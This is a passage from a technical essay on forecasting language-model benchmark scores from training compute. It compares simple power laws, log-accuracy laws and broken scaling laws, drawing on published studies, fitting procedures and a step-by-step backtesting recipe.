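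Fitting a one-break scaling law requires estimating the break's position and width and the limit a, as well as the slope change, so the true thresholds must be higher than those in the table. How much higher depends on the curve. For a particular benchmark, one could estimate this by simulation, generating artificial runs from a known curve, adding 3% noise, fitting both laws and repeating the process a few thousand times.

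### Noise and bias in the Apple forecasts

By a rough estimate from these figures, noise of 0.8 points in each run would give the log-accuracy law in the Apple comparison an average miss of about 0.7 points on the held-out models, even if the law had exactly the right shape. Most of that miss would come from noise in the held-out scores themselves. The law's actual average miss was 1.5 points on the same five benchmarks and 3.0 points on HellaSwag.

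Much of the excess is probably bias from assuming that accuracy approaches 100%. Adding a ceiling removed most of the error on HellaSwag, although changing the fitting method may have helped too.

The broken law's largest miss on these five benchmarks, 5.6 points on ARC-Easy, looks more like variance. The miss is about seven times the typical noise, even though the law's formula can follow a smooth S-curve over the measured range. A poorly determined final slope could produce a miss that large, and would be consistent with the law's closer fits but worse average forecasts. One bad forecast cannot establish the cause, but refitting the law to many random subsets of the small runs would show whether the ARC-Easy forecast varies widely between subsets.

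### Why constants trade off against each other

Noise shifts the fitted constants together. In M2, as the worked forecast showed, a higher exponent c can offset a higher limit a, so the runs determine a combination of the constants much better than either one alone.

If the 40 evenly spread runs have a true exponent of 0.14, a true limit close to zero and an error rate of 30% at the cut-off, then to a first approximation the estimates of a and c have a correlation of 0.99. With 3% noise, the standard error of the limit is about 6 percentage points. The standard error of the forecast at 6.7 times the compute rises from 0.44 noise units for M1 to about 1.4 for M2.

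As with a break, a limit is worth estimating only if its true value exceeds its standard error. On this benchmark, a developer who suspects that 2% of the questions have wrong answers would do better to ignore them, or to fix the limit at 2%, than to estimate it from the data. A simple power law with a limit can therefore be as unstable as a law with a break in a known place.

A fit to real training runs shows the same trade-off. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* fits M2 to the loss of language models with 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters, trained with AdamW, a standard optimiser. The paper repeats the fit with different upper bounds on the limit. Compute is in petaFLOP-hours (1 petaFLOP-hour = 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs). The last two columns are calculated from the published constants, with the largest run taken to be 220 petaFLOP-hours.

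| Fitted limit a | Scale b | Exponent c | Loss at the largest run | Loss at 100 times that compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.013 | 3.20 | 0.048 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| 0.118 | 3.10 | 0.050 | 2.49 | 2.00 |
| 0.372 | 2.84 | 0.055 | 2.48 | 2.01 |
| 0.885 | 2.32 | 0.068 | 2.49 | 2.06 |
| 1.046 | 2.16 | 0.074 | 2.50 | 2.08 |

The exponent rises by 54% from the first row to the last, yet the predicted losses differ by less than 1% at the largest run and by only about 4% at 100 times its compute. The scale also adjusts, so a + b, the loss at one petaFLOP-hour, stays at about 3.21 in every row. An exponent from such a fit means little without the limit fitted with it, and two fits with very different exponents can still give similar forecasts. These results are for losses, not benchmark accuracies. The algebra is the same when M2 describes an error rate, but benchmark scores are usually noisier, which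 makes the constants harder to estimate.

The paper treats the unstable exponent as a sign that M2 has blended two regimes, and it adds a second power-law term. This raises R² from 0.9971 to 0.99996 for AdamW, which is good evidence of curvature that M2 cannot fit. However, the paper gives two versions of the five-constant fit, and their constants differ. The steeper term has a scale of 0.506 and an exponent of 0.191 in one version, but 0.405 and 0.211 in the other. Both versions predict a loss of about 2.14 or 2.15 at 100 times the largest compute, so the differences between the constants again mostly cancel out.

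The compensation can fail over longer distances. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) searched for every set of constants that fits a series of losses almost as well as the best set. Its method divides the space of possible constants into boxes, calculates the best fit that any point in each box could achieve, and discards the boxes where that fit is not good enough. For M2, the remaining constants form a long, curved region.

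On one artificial series, two fits had fitting errors within 1% of the lowest possible, but at 300 times the range of the data, one implied 74.6 times as much compute as the other to reach the same loss. Both curves are simple power laws with a limit, so this ambiguity does not come from breaks.

Mlodozeniec and Frei fitted a five-constant law, with separate terms for model size and data, to four published series of training runs, including the Apple models. Fits at least as good as the one from the standard procedure gave estimates of compute that differed by factors of 14 to 146. Part of that spread arose because the procedure had stopped at fitting errors 2% to 180% above the lowest possible. The spread also looks larger in compute than it would in loss, because loss curves are shallow. With an exponent of 0.05 and no lower limit on the loss, 75 times the compute lowers the loss by only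 about 19%.

A single fitted curve shows none of this. Lee and colleagues criticize all the usual formulas, including broken laws, for producing one forecast with no estimate of its uncertainty.

### Breaks beyond the data

Better fitting cannot recover a change that the small runs show no sign of. The clearest example is the four-digit addition experiment by Caballero and colleagues, in which the error began to fall much faster at about 415 training examples. They trained a single-block transformer on sets of 144 to 1,008 examples. Each point on their curve is the average of more than 1,000 training runs, so random variation is about 30 times smaller than in a single run.

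Even with the heavy averaging, the forecast succeeded only when the fit included training sets of at least 720 examples, about 1.7 times the size at the break. The largest training set had 1,008 examples, so the successful forecast extended to at most 1.4 times the largest size used in the fit.

Even when the points were generated from the fitted broken law without noise, the fit needed data up to about 415 examples. Noise therefore explains the increase from 415 to 720 examples, but not why the data had to reach the break.

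The formula explains why. Below a break, the factor for that break changes log y by

−c₁f₁ log[1 + (C/d₁)^(1/f₁)]

Suppose the slope change c₁ is 0.1 and a run uses half the compute at which the break occurs. With a gradual break (f₁ = 1), the factor lowers the error rate by about 4%, although changes in b and c₀ can imitate much of that. With a sharp break (f₁ = 0.1), the factor lowers it by about 0.001%. If the noise is 3%, a developer would need about nine million runs at that budget just to bring the standard error of their average down to the size of the effect. With f₁ = 0.01, the effect is smaller than the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic, so even noiseless points would be indistinguishable from those of an unbroken power law.

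Caballero and colleagues also conclude that runs far below a sharp break often do nothing to improve the forecast above it. The earlier runs do help in some of their examples, where the fit includes only one point above the last break. One point cannot determine a slope, but the two segments have to meet, so the earlier runs provide a second point on the new segment. Joining the segments also helps in the straight-line calculation. For a sharp break at a known position 0.75 decades below the cut-off, it gives a standard error of 1.4 noise units at 6.7 times the compute, compared with 1.9 when the developer discards the earlier runs.

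There is no such anchor for a sharp break above the cut-off. Beyond the data, a broken law extends its last fitted segment and M1 extends its only segment. The log-accuracy law does predict a slowdown there, as it does for HumanEval, but only because it assumes an S-shape, not because the small runs show any sign of slowing. If the benchmark follows a different curve, the prediction will be wrong even if the developer has estimated A and α precisely.

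Choosing between the two families can therefore help only if the small runs already show the bend, or if the bend is gradual and has begun to affect those runs. If a sharp break lies beyond them, the developer can only limit the damage by extrapolating less far. An unseen slope change of 0.1 throws the forecast off by 7% at twice the largest compute in the fit, and by 58% at 100 times.

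## Tests across many tasks and forecasts of large models

The case for allowing breaks is stronger if benchmark curves often bend or reverse. Several groups have studied whether they do, across many tasks or with larger models. The main studies did not fit both a simple and a broken law to the same scores, so they show how often curves bend or reverse but not which law extrapolates those curves better.

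### How many tasks improve smoothly

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examines 46 tasks on which Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues had tested a large set of small language models for *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks* (2025). Performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of the tasks (39%). The paper sorts the other 28 into five groups: inverse, nonmonotonic, noisy, trendless and breakthrough scaling.

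Their horizontal axis is the model's loss on held-out text, not compute, but the result still bears on the log-accuracy law. A task counts as smooth if its score is close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. Gadre and colleagues use

error rate = ε − k e^(−γL)

where L is the loss and ε, k and γ are fitted constants. At a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, they model the loss as a power law with a limit, L = E + λC^(−η). Putting the second equation into the first gives

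accuracy = (1 − ε) + k e^(−γE) exp(−γλ C^(−η))

This is the log-accuracy law with A = γλ and α = η, except that the fit also estimates the floor and the ceiling. If the loss follows a power law, the 18 smooth tasks are therefore roughly the ones where a law of this shape should work.

The other 28 tasks do not all call for a broken law. The table compares what the two formulas can do in each case.

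| Behaviour as models improve | Log-accuracy law | Broken law |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth improvement | Has a suitable shape | Has a suitable shape, with more constants to estimate |
| Breakthrough: flat, then an S-shaped rise | Can fit if enough runs score above guessing | Can fit if the runs reach the rise |
| Inverse: scores fall | Cannot fall | Can fall |
| Nonmonotonic: scores change direction | Cannot turn | Can turn, if the runs show it |
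| Noisy | Forecast is uncertain | Forecast is usually more uncertain |
| Trendless | Has no trend to extrapolate | Has no trend to extrapolate |

The log-accuracy law can cover breakthrough tasks because it has a separate α for each benchmark. If α is larger than the loss exponent η, accuracy follows an S-shaped curve against both loss and log compute. The simple law therefore probably has a usable shape in more than 39% of cases, and a developer certainly needs a law with a break in fewer than 61%.

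The models were also small. Training Gadre's two largest configurations took about 6 × 10²¹ and 8 × 10²¹ FLOPs, close to the main cut-off in the Apple study, and most of the others had at most 0.4 billion parameters. Some tasks may show no trend only because nearly all the models scored near chance.

Lourie and colleagues compared ten of the tasks with results from a second project and found a related problem. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the second project because its models covered too narrow a range of loss. CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, changed direction in Gadre's results but improved cleanly in the second project's. The two projects used different model designs, prompts, numbers of answer options and, for some tests, different versions. One version of SIQA, a social-reasoning test, had incorrect answer labels. A reversal may therefore come from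 the way researchers ran the test, and a curve fitted to such a reversal would not transfer to another setup.

The held-out text used to measure loss can also change how training datasets compare. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on web pages from C4, models trained on C4 and on RedPajama, another text collection, followed the same HellaSwag curve. When they measured loss on computer code instead, the C4 models appeared much better than the RedPajama models at the same loss. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, switching from web pages to code reversed which training data looked better. Fitting accuracy directly to compute avoids having to choose a held-out text, whether or not the curve has breaks.

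In the version published at EMNLP, Lourie and colleagues argue that structural breaks make it impossible to extrapolate from small models to large ones. This is right when a sharp break lies beyond the small runs but too strong when the break lies within them, since Caballero's broken law forecast the later part of the four-digit addition curve once the fit included enough runs past the break.

### Where the bends come from

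Some abilities appear only after a model has become good enough at predicting text. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* by training more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. On eight of twelve datasets, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. Scores on the other four (the arithmetic test GSM8K, its Chinese translation, and the exam question collections MMLU and C-Eval) stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to climb.

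Du and colleagues found that, on the two exam collections, the probability the models assigned to the correct answer also improved only below the threshold. The flat start was therefore not just a result of scoring each answer as right or wrong.

The more worrying result for a developer is that 28 of the smaller models, with up to 6 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens, all scored close to guessing on all four datasets. None of them could have used more than about 1.8 × 10²² FLOPs. A broken law fitted to their scores would have had only a flat line to extend, and the log-accuracy law would have had almost no usable points. The rise in scores appeared only in the longer runs, which used models with up to 32 billion parameters.

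The Apple models reached about 39% on GSM8K with only 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs. A tenth of their training data was mathematics problems with solutions, which probably explains much of the difference. The compute at which a benchmark curve starts to rise therefore depends partly on the training data, so a developer cannot infer it from another team's models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) gives an older example, three BIG-Bench tasks on which error stayed near 100% for models trained with up to about 10²² FLOPs, even though their loss on the same tasks was improving.

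Multiple-choice scoring can also make the trend of scores with compute less regular. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues tracked individual questions from twelve benchmarks across five families of models. For each question, they calculated the correlation between score and compute. On ARC-Challenge, when the score was the log probability of the correct answer, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75. When they compared the correct answer only with the other options, the share fell to about 40%, and scoring the answer as right or wrong lowered it further. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

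Accuracy also depends on the probabilities a model gives the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4 on a four-option question. It answers correctly if each wrong option has 0.2, but incorrectly if one of them has 0.6. The probabilities of the correct and wrong options tended to rise together as compute increased, but for a given probability on the correct option, the probability on the wrong ones varied by orders of magnitude.

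Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these fluctuations do not simply average out over a benchmark. Yet the log-accuracy law accounted for 98.6% of the variation in small-run scores on five of the six multiple-choice benchmarks in the Apple study. Both findings can be true, because answers to single questions can flip erratically between right and wrong while the total score over a thousand questions rises steadily, as long as the flips happen at different scales. Schaeffer and colleagues explain why accuracy is noisier than log probability, but they did not fit either type of curve to whole benchmarks.

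### Averages and single tasks

Gadre and colleagues got very good forecasts by averaging over tasks. They trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three text collections, then forecast the error rate of the 6.9-billion-parameter models from much smaller ones. They used a two-stage method, a type that did poorly on the Apple data. The table gives the gap between forecast and measured error as a percentage of the measured error.

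| Training data | Average of 17 tasks | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.14% | 28.96% | 15.01% | 16.80% | 79.58% |
| RedPajama | 0.05% | 5.21% | 14.39% | 8.44% | 25.73% |
| RefinedWeb | 2.94% | 26.06% | 16.55% | 1.92% | 81.96% |

The forecasts of the average missed by about 1% and those of single tasks by about 27%. If the single-task errors were independent, averaging 17 tasks would still leave an error of about 6.5%, so the results of 0.05% and 0.14% were probably partly luck. They were also fragile, since each second-stage curve had three constants and was fitted to only six models. Removing the 1.4-billion-parameter model from that stage raised the RedPajama error from 0.05% to 10.64%. It also raised the extrapolation ratio from about 24 to about 280, by the usual estimate of compute.

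Averaging favors a simple law because it hides breaks. A sudden gain of ten points on one task raises the average of 17 tasks by only 0.6 points, and when tasks break at different scales, their average rises gradually. Gadre and colleagues also chose the 17 tasks on which at least one model with 154 million parameters scored ten points above guessing, which removed most tasks with a long flat start. So although their success and Lourie's figure of 39% come from the same models, the two results don't conflict. A developer who needs only a broad average has less reason to allow for breaks than one who needs a forecast for a particular task.

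### Forecasts of larger and released models

OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's coding score remains the best-known successful extrapolation across a large gap in compute. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, the company registered its HumanEval predictions before training finished, using models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The researchers therefore could not have adjusted the curve after seeing the result.

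However, this test was easier than forecasting the whole benchmark. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and split the rest into six groups by difficulty. It fitted its power law only to problems that every model could solve at least once in a large number of attempts, because it could not reliably estimate very low pass rates. This excluded much of the flat region where a break would matter most. The published plot shows a very accurate forecast for the third-easiest group. Forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 fell short of the forecast on the easiest problems. The report gives no numerical errors and does not compare the power law with another curve.

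The same report describes a task on which extrapolation failed. On Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model can judge a bet by its odds rather than its outcome, performance had worsened with scale, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Neither law would have forecast the reversal, because the log-accuracy law cannot represent falling performance and a broken law fitted only to the declining scores would most likely have predicted a further decline.

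Researchers can also fit a curve to models that other organisations have released, as Owen did with many open models in *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024). Gadre and colleagues object that such a study does not control for differences in architecture, training code, optimisation and data. If a curve combines several developers' models, a bend may result from a change of developer rather than from compute.

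A more controlled test uses one family. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, used Pythia, a set of open models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They forecast the largest model's GSM8K pass rate from cheaper models and partly trained versions, with the equation

−log(pass rate) = E + A / C^α

This has the same form as the log-accuracy law with a fitted ceiling. The target model took about 2.16 × 10²² FLOPs, slightly less than the largest Apple run. With one attempt per problem, the forecasts became reliable only when the fit included models within about a factor of 100 of the target's compute. With 10,000 attempts per problem, they had to be within a factor of about 30.

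Even the reliable one-attempt forecasts missed −log(pass rate) by about 10%. If the true pass rate were 5%, an error of that size would give a forecast of 3.7% or 6.7%, which is off by less than two percentage points but by more than a quarter of the true rate.

The team also tried a five-constant version with separate terms for model size and training tokens. It fit the models more closely but did not forecast the largest one significantly better. This matches the Apple finding that a closer fit to the small runs need not improve the forecast, although the extra constants in this version do not represent breaks.

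The fitted ceiling is also a reason for caution. With one attempt, E was about 2, which implies that no amount of compute could raise the pass rate above e^(−2), or about 14%, but the larger Apple models averaged about 58% on the same benchmark. Pythia's ceiling is therefore not a limit for language models in general. It may reflect Pythia's training data, or E may have absorbed curvature in the fit.

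*Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) predicts performance from prompt length as well as training compute. It fits its curves to Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and reports that they generalise well to held-out models spanning three orders of magnitude in compute. That is encouraging for smooth curves that level off, but the span covers only the range of the held-out models and doesn't measure how far any forecast went beyond the data.

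### Bends that compute did not cause

A curve against compute assumes that nothing else important changes along the way. Among released models, at least four other things often do.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review, describes evidence that a model's loss corresponds closely to its abilities when the training data stay fixed, even if the architecture or tokeniser changes. If a developer adds more mathematics or code to the data for larger runs, that change alone can make scores jump.

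Gadre and colleagues found that loss curves for different ratios of training tokens to parameters are nearly parallel on a log-log plot. The exponent stays about the same, but the level shifts. If the ratio changes within a series of models, the points move from one line to another, which can look like a break. In Pythia, the largest model saw 25 tokens per parameter, while the smallest would have seen more than 21,000 if trained on 300 billion tokens.

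Developers usually train a model further after pre-training, for instance to follow instructions. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that models with similar pre-training compute can differ substantially in reasoning and instruction following, so it estimates the score a developer can expect to attain at a given compute budget rather than an average trend. The effect of post-training depends on the test. OpenAI found that GPT-4 did equally well on multiple-choice exams before and after post-training. Methods also improve from one model family to the next. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) warns that forecasts based on compute within one family miss this progress and would underestimate future scores.

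**Contamination.** A model may have seen the test questions during training. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect this happened with INCITE, one of the five model families in their multiple-choice study, because its results differed slightly from the others'. OpenAI found that parts of BIG-Bench had accidentally been included in GPT-4's training data, so it excluded that benchmark from its results. It had also deliberately trained GPT-4 on part of the GSM8K training set, which makes the model's 92% on that test hard to compare with the scores of models that weren't trained on those problems.

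In all four cases, a broken law may fit the scores better than a simple one because it can fit the jump. Its extrapolation would then extend a slope that partly reflects a change of recipe. The main Apple comparison avoids much of this problem because it keeps the data mixture and token ratio fixed and tests models without post-training. It therefore compares the two curves more cleanly, but its results apply less well to the models that companies release.

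### The distance to frontier models

The largest Apple run took 3.77 × 10²² FLOPs. The research organisation Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, and estimates that the compute behind frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Larger runs may have taken place since that estimate. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post, relays a lower figure from Anthropic, which stated that its frontier models mostly used no more than 10²⁶ FLOPs, including post-training. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov argues that the statement covers most of the company's 2026 models and is consistent with the largest having used more.

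These figures are about 2,700 and 13,000 times the compute of the largest Apple run. The study tested forecasts only up to a ratio of 6.7.

The earlier worked forecast shows how the choice of curve matters over such a distance. Its two models scored 47.5% at 10²⁰ FLOPs and 70% at 6 × 10²¹, and every curve below passes through both points.

| Curve | Forecast at 4 × 10²² FLOPs | Forecast at 10²⁶ FLOPs |
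|---|---|---|
| Log-accuracy law | 78.2% | 95.2% |
| Log-accuracy law, normalised ceiling of 0.9 | 77.3% | 90.0% |
| M1 | 76.9% | 92.1% |
| M2, remaining error of 20% | 74.2% | 79.4% |
| Sharp break at 6 × 10²¹, slower after | 72.7% | 81.5% |
| Sharp break at 6 × 10²¹, faster after | 81.3% | 97.4% |

The highest forecast error rate is about 1.5 times the lowest at the nearer target and about eight times the lowest at 10²⁶ FLOPs. The simple curves are no safer as a group, because at the larger target the assumed ceiling affects the forecast as much as a break does.

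The constants that Krajewski and colleagues fitted to their own models show the same problem. Their broken law for ARC-Challenge levels off at 59% accuracy, yet GPT-4 scored 96.3% on that benchmark in 2023. The log-accuracy law with a fitted ceiling limits HellaSwag accuracy to about 93%, assuming guessing scores 25%, and GPT-4 scored 95.3%. GPT-4 had different training data and saw worked examples in its prompts, so these scores do not test the forecasts directly. But they show that a fitted limit can help at ratios of up to 6.7 and still be too low for larger models.

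The two-constant log-accuracy law cannot exceed 100%, unlike the broken law fitted to GSM8K, and it gives about 97% on that benchmark at 10²⁶ FLOPs. However, a forecast this close to 100% depends heavily on how many questions have faulty answers, which the law does not account for.

A developer planning a run of 10²⁶ FLOPs would therefore need much larger trial runs than Apple's. To stay within the hundredfold range in which the Pythia forecasts worked, the developer would need a trial run of 10²⁴ FLOPs, or 1% of the final run's compute. Staying within the ratio of 6.7 that Apple tested would require a trial run of about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, which is 15% of the final run's compute and 400 times the compute of Apple's largest model.

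## Fitting procedures and how to select a form in advance

Two teams can fit the same formula to the same runs and get different forecasts, because each team decides what the fitting program minimises, where its search for the constants starts and which runs it uses. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that many omit details needed to reproduce their conclusions. Its team also varied these choices on existing models and on models it trained itself, and found the results fragile. The survey offers a checklist for reporting a fit but does not prescribe a method, because no known method guarantees a good fit.

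### Fitting a broken law

Caballero and colleagues describe their procedure in an appendix. For a law with a given number of breaks, it goes as follows:

1. Try a grid of values for all the constants, and keep the combination that gives the smallest average of [log(y + 1) − log(ŷ + 1)]².
2. Start a non-linear least-squares routine from that combination, and let it reduce the same quantity further.
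3. To choose the number of breaks, withhold the few largest runs below the cut-off, fit laws with different numbers of breaks to the rest, and keep the number that best predicts the withheld runs.
4. If the smallest runs contain a sharp break that no longer matters, crop them, choosing the crop point in the same way.

The grid search supplies a starting point for the least-squares routine, which moves downhill from there and can stop at a poor solution. The search soon takes a lot of compute, because with ten values per constant, a law with one break has a million combinations to try and a law with two has a billion. Fitting is also difficult when the slope change is close to zero, because the break's position and width then have almost no effect on the curve.

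Adding 1 inside the logarithm keeps the calculation stable, but it gives more weight to runs with high error rates. Suppose a curve is 10% too high at error rates of both 40% and 10%. The two misses count equally under RMSLE, the measure Caballero and colleagues use to judge forecasts, but the first counts almost ten times as much in the fitting formula. Small runs usually have the higher error rates, so they influence the fit more than they would under RMSLE, although the large runs are closer to the compute range being forecast.

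The third step can also select the wrong number of breaks, because it tests shorter forecasts than the developer needs. The main Apple fit has 40 runs spread roughly evenly over 3.3 decades of compute, so withholding the four largest runs tests a forecast over a factor of only about 2. The largest Apple run is a factor of 6.5 beyond the fitted runs, and testing a forecast that long would require withholding about ten runs.

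Lee and colleagues found out how much these choices matter when they refitted the broken law. The code they received from Caballero's team contained no rule for choosing breaks or crop points, and their follow-up questions went unanswered. They therefore tried four versions, with these average RMSLEs:

| Points withheld to choose the breaks | Cropping | Image curves | Language curves | Double descent |
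|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last 10% | No | 0.041 | 0.022 | 0.047 |
| Last point | No | 0.043 | 0.019 | 0.038 |
| Last 10% | Yes | 0.058 | 0.023 | 0.048 |
| Last point | Yes | 0.057 | 0.023 | 0.099 |

The two language averages for the last-point versions leave out some failed fits. Lee and colleagues used the first version in their main comparison, where the broken law narrowly beat M4 on the image curves (0.0406 against 0.0415). With any of the other three versions, M4 would have come out ahead. On double descent, the last version does worse than even M4. Cropping raised the image error by a third or more, probably because it discards data and adds one more choice that depends on a few noisy points.

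### Fitting the log-accuracy law

For the version of their law with separate terms for parameters and tokens, Krajewski and colleagues minimised the Huber loss with L-BFGS-B, a gradient-based optimiser that can keep each constant within bounds. The Huber loss squares small residuals but counts those above a threshold only in proportion to their size. Their threshold was 0.001, so low that the fit nearly minimises the average absolute residual. A run ten times as far from the curve as another therefore adds about ten times as much to the total, instead of a hundred times as much under least squares.

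Bounds can also show that the data do not determine a constant. *Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data* (2026) fits M2 to seven points at a time, limits the exponent to between 0 and 3, and flags every fit whose exponent ends at the upper bound. A developer can likewise flag a fitted break that ends up at the edge of its permitted range.

The Apple team dropped runs that scored less than 5 points above chance because they were too noisy. Part of the problem is that fitting the law as a straight line through log(−log Q), where Q is normalised accuracy, magnifies sampling error near both chance and the ceiling. On a four-option test with 1,000 questions, sampling error alone shifts log(−log Q) by about 0.06 when Q is 0.37, 0.13 when Q is 0.05, and 0.16 when Q is 0.95. The 5-point rule removes the runs near chance but keeps the equally troublesome ones near the ceiling.

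Dropping runs by score also introduces a bias. A model whose true score is 4 points above chance passes the rule only when sampling noise raises its score, so the runs that remain near the threshold score too high on average. This flattens the fitted curve and makes the forecast for a large model too low. A developer can avoid this by excluding every run below a chosen compute budget, regardless of score, or by keeping all the runs and weighting them. With weights based on the sampling errors above, a run at 0.05 would count about a fifth as much as a run at 0.37.

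### Getting more from the small runs

Part of the noise comes from a model's random initial weights. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* reports that differences in these weights can change a language model's loss by up to 4%. It also reports that including checkpoints, versions of a model saved during training, greatly improves the fit of a scaling law.

Checkpoints need careful handling in a fit against compute alone, because a half-trained model has seen only half as many tokens per parameter as the finished one. Checkpoints from the same run also share its random variation, so 20 of them contain less information than 20 separate runs. The guide suggests another way to reduce the training needed for a fit, by borrowing the shape of the curve from another model family. A scaling law from one family and a single model from a second were sometimes enough to predict the second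 family's performance accurately. Borrowing the exponent would spare a developer from estimating it from a few noisy runs, provided that the two families improve at the same rate.

### Averaging over many possible curves

Lee and colleagues avoid picking a single best curve. They train a neural network to take the measured part of a curve and return a probability distribution for the rest. Its training data are 1.6 million artificial curves of three kinds:

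- curves that fall without a break
- curves that fall throughout but have one to three breaks
- curves that fall, rise and then fall again

The falling pieces follow M3 or M4, and random noise is added to every curve. This mixture is the method's prior, meaning its assumptions about which curves are likely before it is given any data. Training took about 2.6 hours on one graphics processor. The trained network forecasts a new curve in a single step, and nobody has to choose the number of breaks.

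The team tested it on the Google collection, curves from small GPT-style models, 192 language-model training curves collected for the *Hitchhiker's Guide*, and 16 double-descent curves. The table gives average RMSLEs.

| Data | Curves | M1 | M4 | Broken law | Bayesian network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 72 | 0.105 | 0.042 | 0.041 | 0.028 |
| Language tasks and small GPT-style models | 44 | 0.059 | 0.025 | 0.022 | 0.019 |
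| Language-model training | 192 | 0.073 | 0.041 | 0.100 | 0.027 |
| Double descent | 16 | 0.114 | 0.091 | 0.047 | 0.034 |

The network has the lowest average in every row, although M4 did better on the translation and language-modelling curves in the second row. Lee and colleagues suspect that those curves are so simple that a prior that allows reversals only makes predictions worse.

The most useful result for choosing between simple and broken laws comes from adding breaks to the artificial curves, whose prior had none. This lowered the error from 0.038 to 0.032 on images and from 0.032 to 0.027 on language-model training, and left it at 0.015 on the second group. Breaks therefore helped on the same curves where a single fitted broken law was the worst formula. This suggests that the forecasts there were poor because they relied on one badly determined curve, not because they allowed for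 breaks.

Averaging over many sets of constants does not solve the problem by itself. When Lee and colleagues did this for the broken law, using a standard sampling method, the image error rose from 0.041 to 0.065 and varied widely between repetitions. The network's advantage probably comes from a prior that makes strange curves unlikely.

The network's estimates of uncertainty are better than those of its rivals on three of the four groups, but they are still poor. The mean squared difference between the confidence it assigned to its predictions and how often they came true was 0.051 on images, 0.115 on the language group, 0.062 on language-model training and 0.083 on double descent. The square roots give typical gaps of 23 to 34 percentage points, so a developer should not assume that the network's 90% intervals will contain the true value 90% of the time.

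The intervals also leave out the risk that a new break follows a steady decline. The network is never trained on such cases, because in the artificial curves that only fall, the measured part always reaches the last segment. Lee and colleagues made this choice because almost anything could happen after such a break, and allowing for it would make every forecast extremely uncertain. That is reasonable for a general-purpose method, but a developer about to pay for a large run may care about this risk. None of the test curves showed benchmark accuracy against compute for models that grow together with their data, so how well the method forecasts Apple-style runs is unknown.

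The uncertainty in the network's predictions can also help researchers choose which run to train next. Starting from four points on each curve, Lee and colleagues repeatedly added the point with the most uncertain prediction, and the network's forecasts improved faster than those of the other methods. However, this rule doesn't account for compute, and the most informative run may well require the most compute.

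Averaging just two formulas is much easier. The forecast error of an equally weighted average never exceeds the mean of the two formulas' forecast errors in absolute terms, and it is smaller when one forecast is too high and the other too low. On the Apple benchmarks, averaging the log-accuracy and broken laws would have given an MAE of at most 2.3 points, compared with 2.0 and 2.5 for the individual laws. On ARC-Easy, where the broken law missed by 5.6 points, the average would have missed by at most 3.7.

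### Choosing by the fit to small runs

Statisticians often choose between formulas with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a close fit and charges for each constant:

AIC = n log(RSS/n) + 2k

Here n is the number of runs, k is the number of constants and RSS is the sum of squared residuals. The formula with the lower value is preferred, and a difference of more than 10 usually counts as decisive.

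Krajewski and colleagues report the fit to the small runs for five multiple-choice benchmarks. The typical residual on these was 1.1 points for the log-accuracy law and 0.7 for the broken law. With 40 runs, the closer fit lowers the broken law's AIC by about 36, while the penalty for its four extra constants raises it by only 8. AIC would therefore strongly favor the broken law, even though its forecasts for the large models were worse on average.

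AIC estimates how well a formula would predict new runs at the same compute budgets as the runs used to fit it. It does not measure how well the formula extrapolates to larger budgets, so a developer needs to test the formula's forecasts directly.

### A test on past runs

A developer who has already trained a series of models can rehearse the real forecast at smaller scales.

1. Fix the benchmark, the measure of error and the largest acceptable miss before making any forecast. Divide the compute of the planned run by that of the largest existing run to get the extrapolation ratio.
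2. Collect runs with the same data mixture, token ratio and test prompts. Exclude runs by compute, not by score, and give both formulas the same runs and the same guessing level.
3. Set the first cut-off where there are about twice as many runs below it as the larger formula has constants, which means 12 for a law with one break.
4. Fit both formulas to the runs below the cut-off, and forecast the run that lies above it by the chosen extrapolation ratio. Choose the number of breaks, the crop point and the starting values without looking at any run above the cut-off.
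5. Move the cut-off upward and repeat, keeping the extrapolation ratio constant. In the Apple sweep the distance shrank as the cut-off rose, which mixed two effects.
6. At each cut-off, subtract one formula's absolute miss from the other's. Record also whether each forecast was too high or too low.
7. Fit both formulas to all the runs, forecast the planned one, and resample the runs to get an interval for each forecast.
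8. If the two forecasts differ by more than the acceptable miss, report both.

Pairing the errors in step 6 matters because both formulas are tested on the same large model, so much of the chance variation in that model's performance cancels in the difference. The differences are still not independent, because successive fits share most of their runs, so an ordinary standard error will understate the uncertainty.

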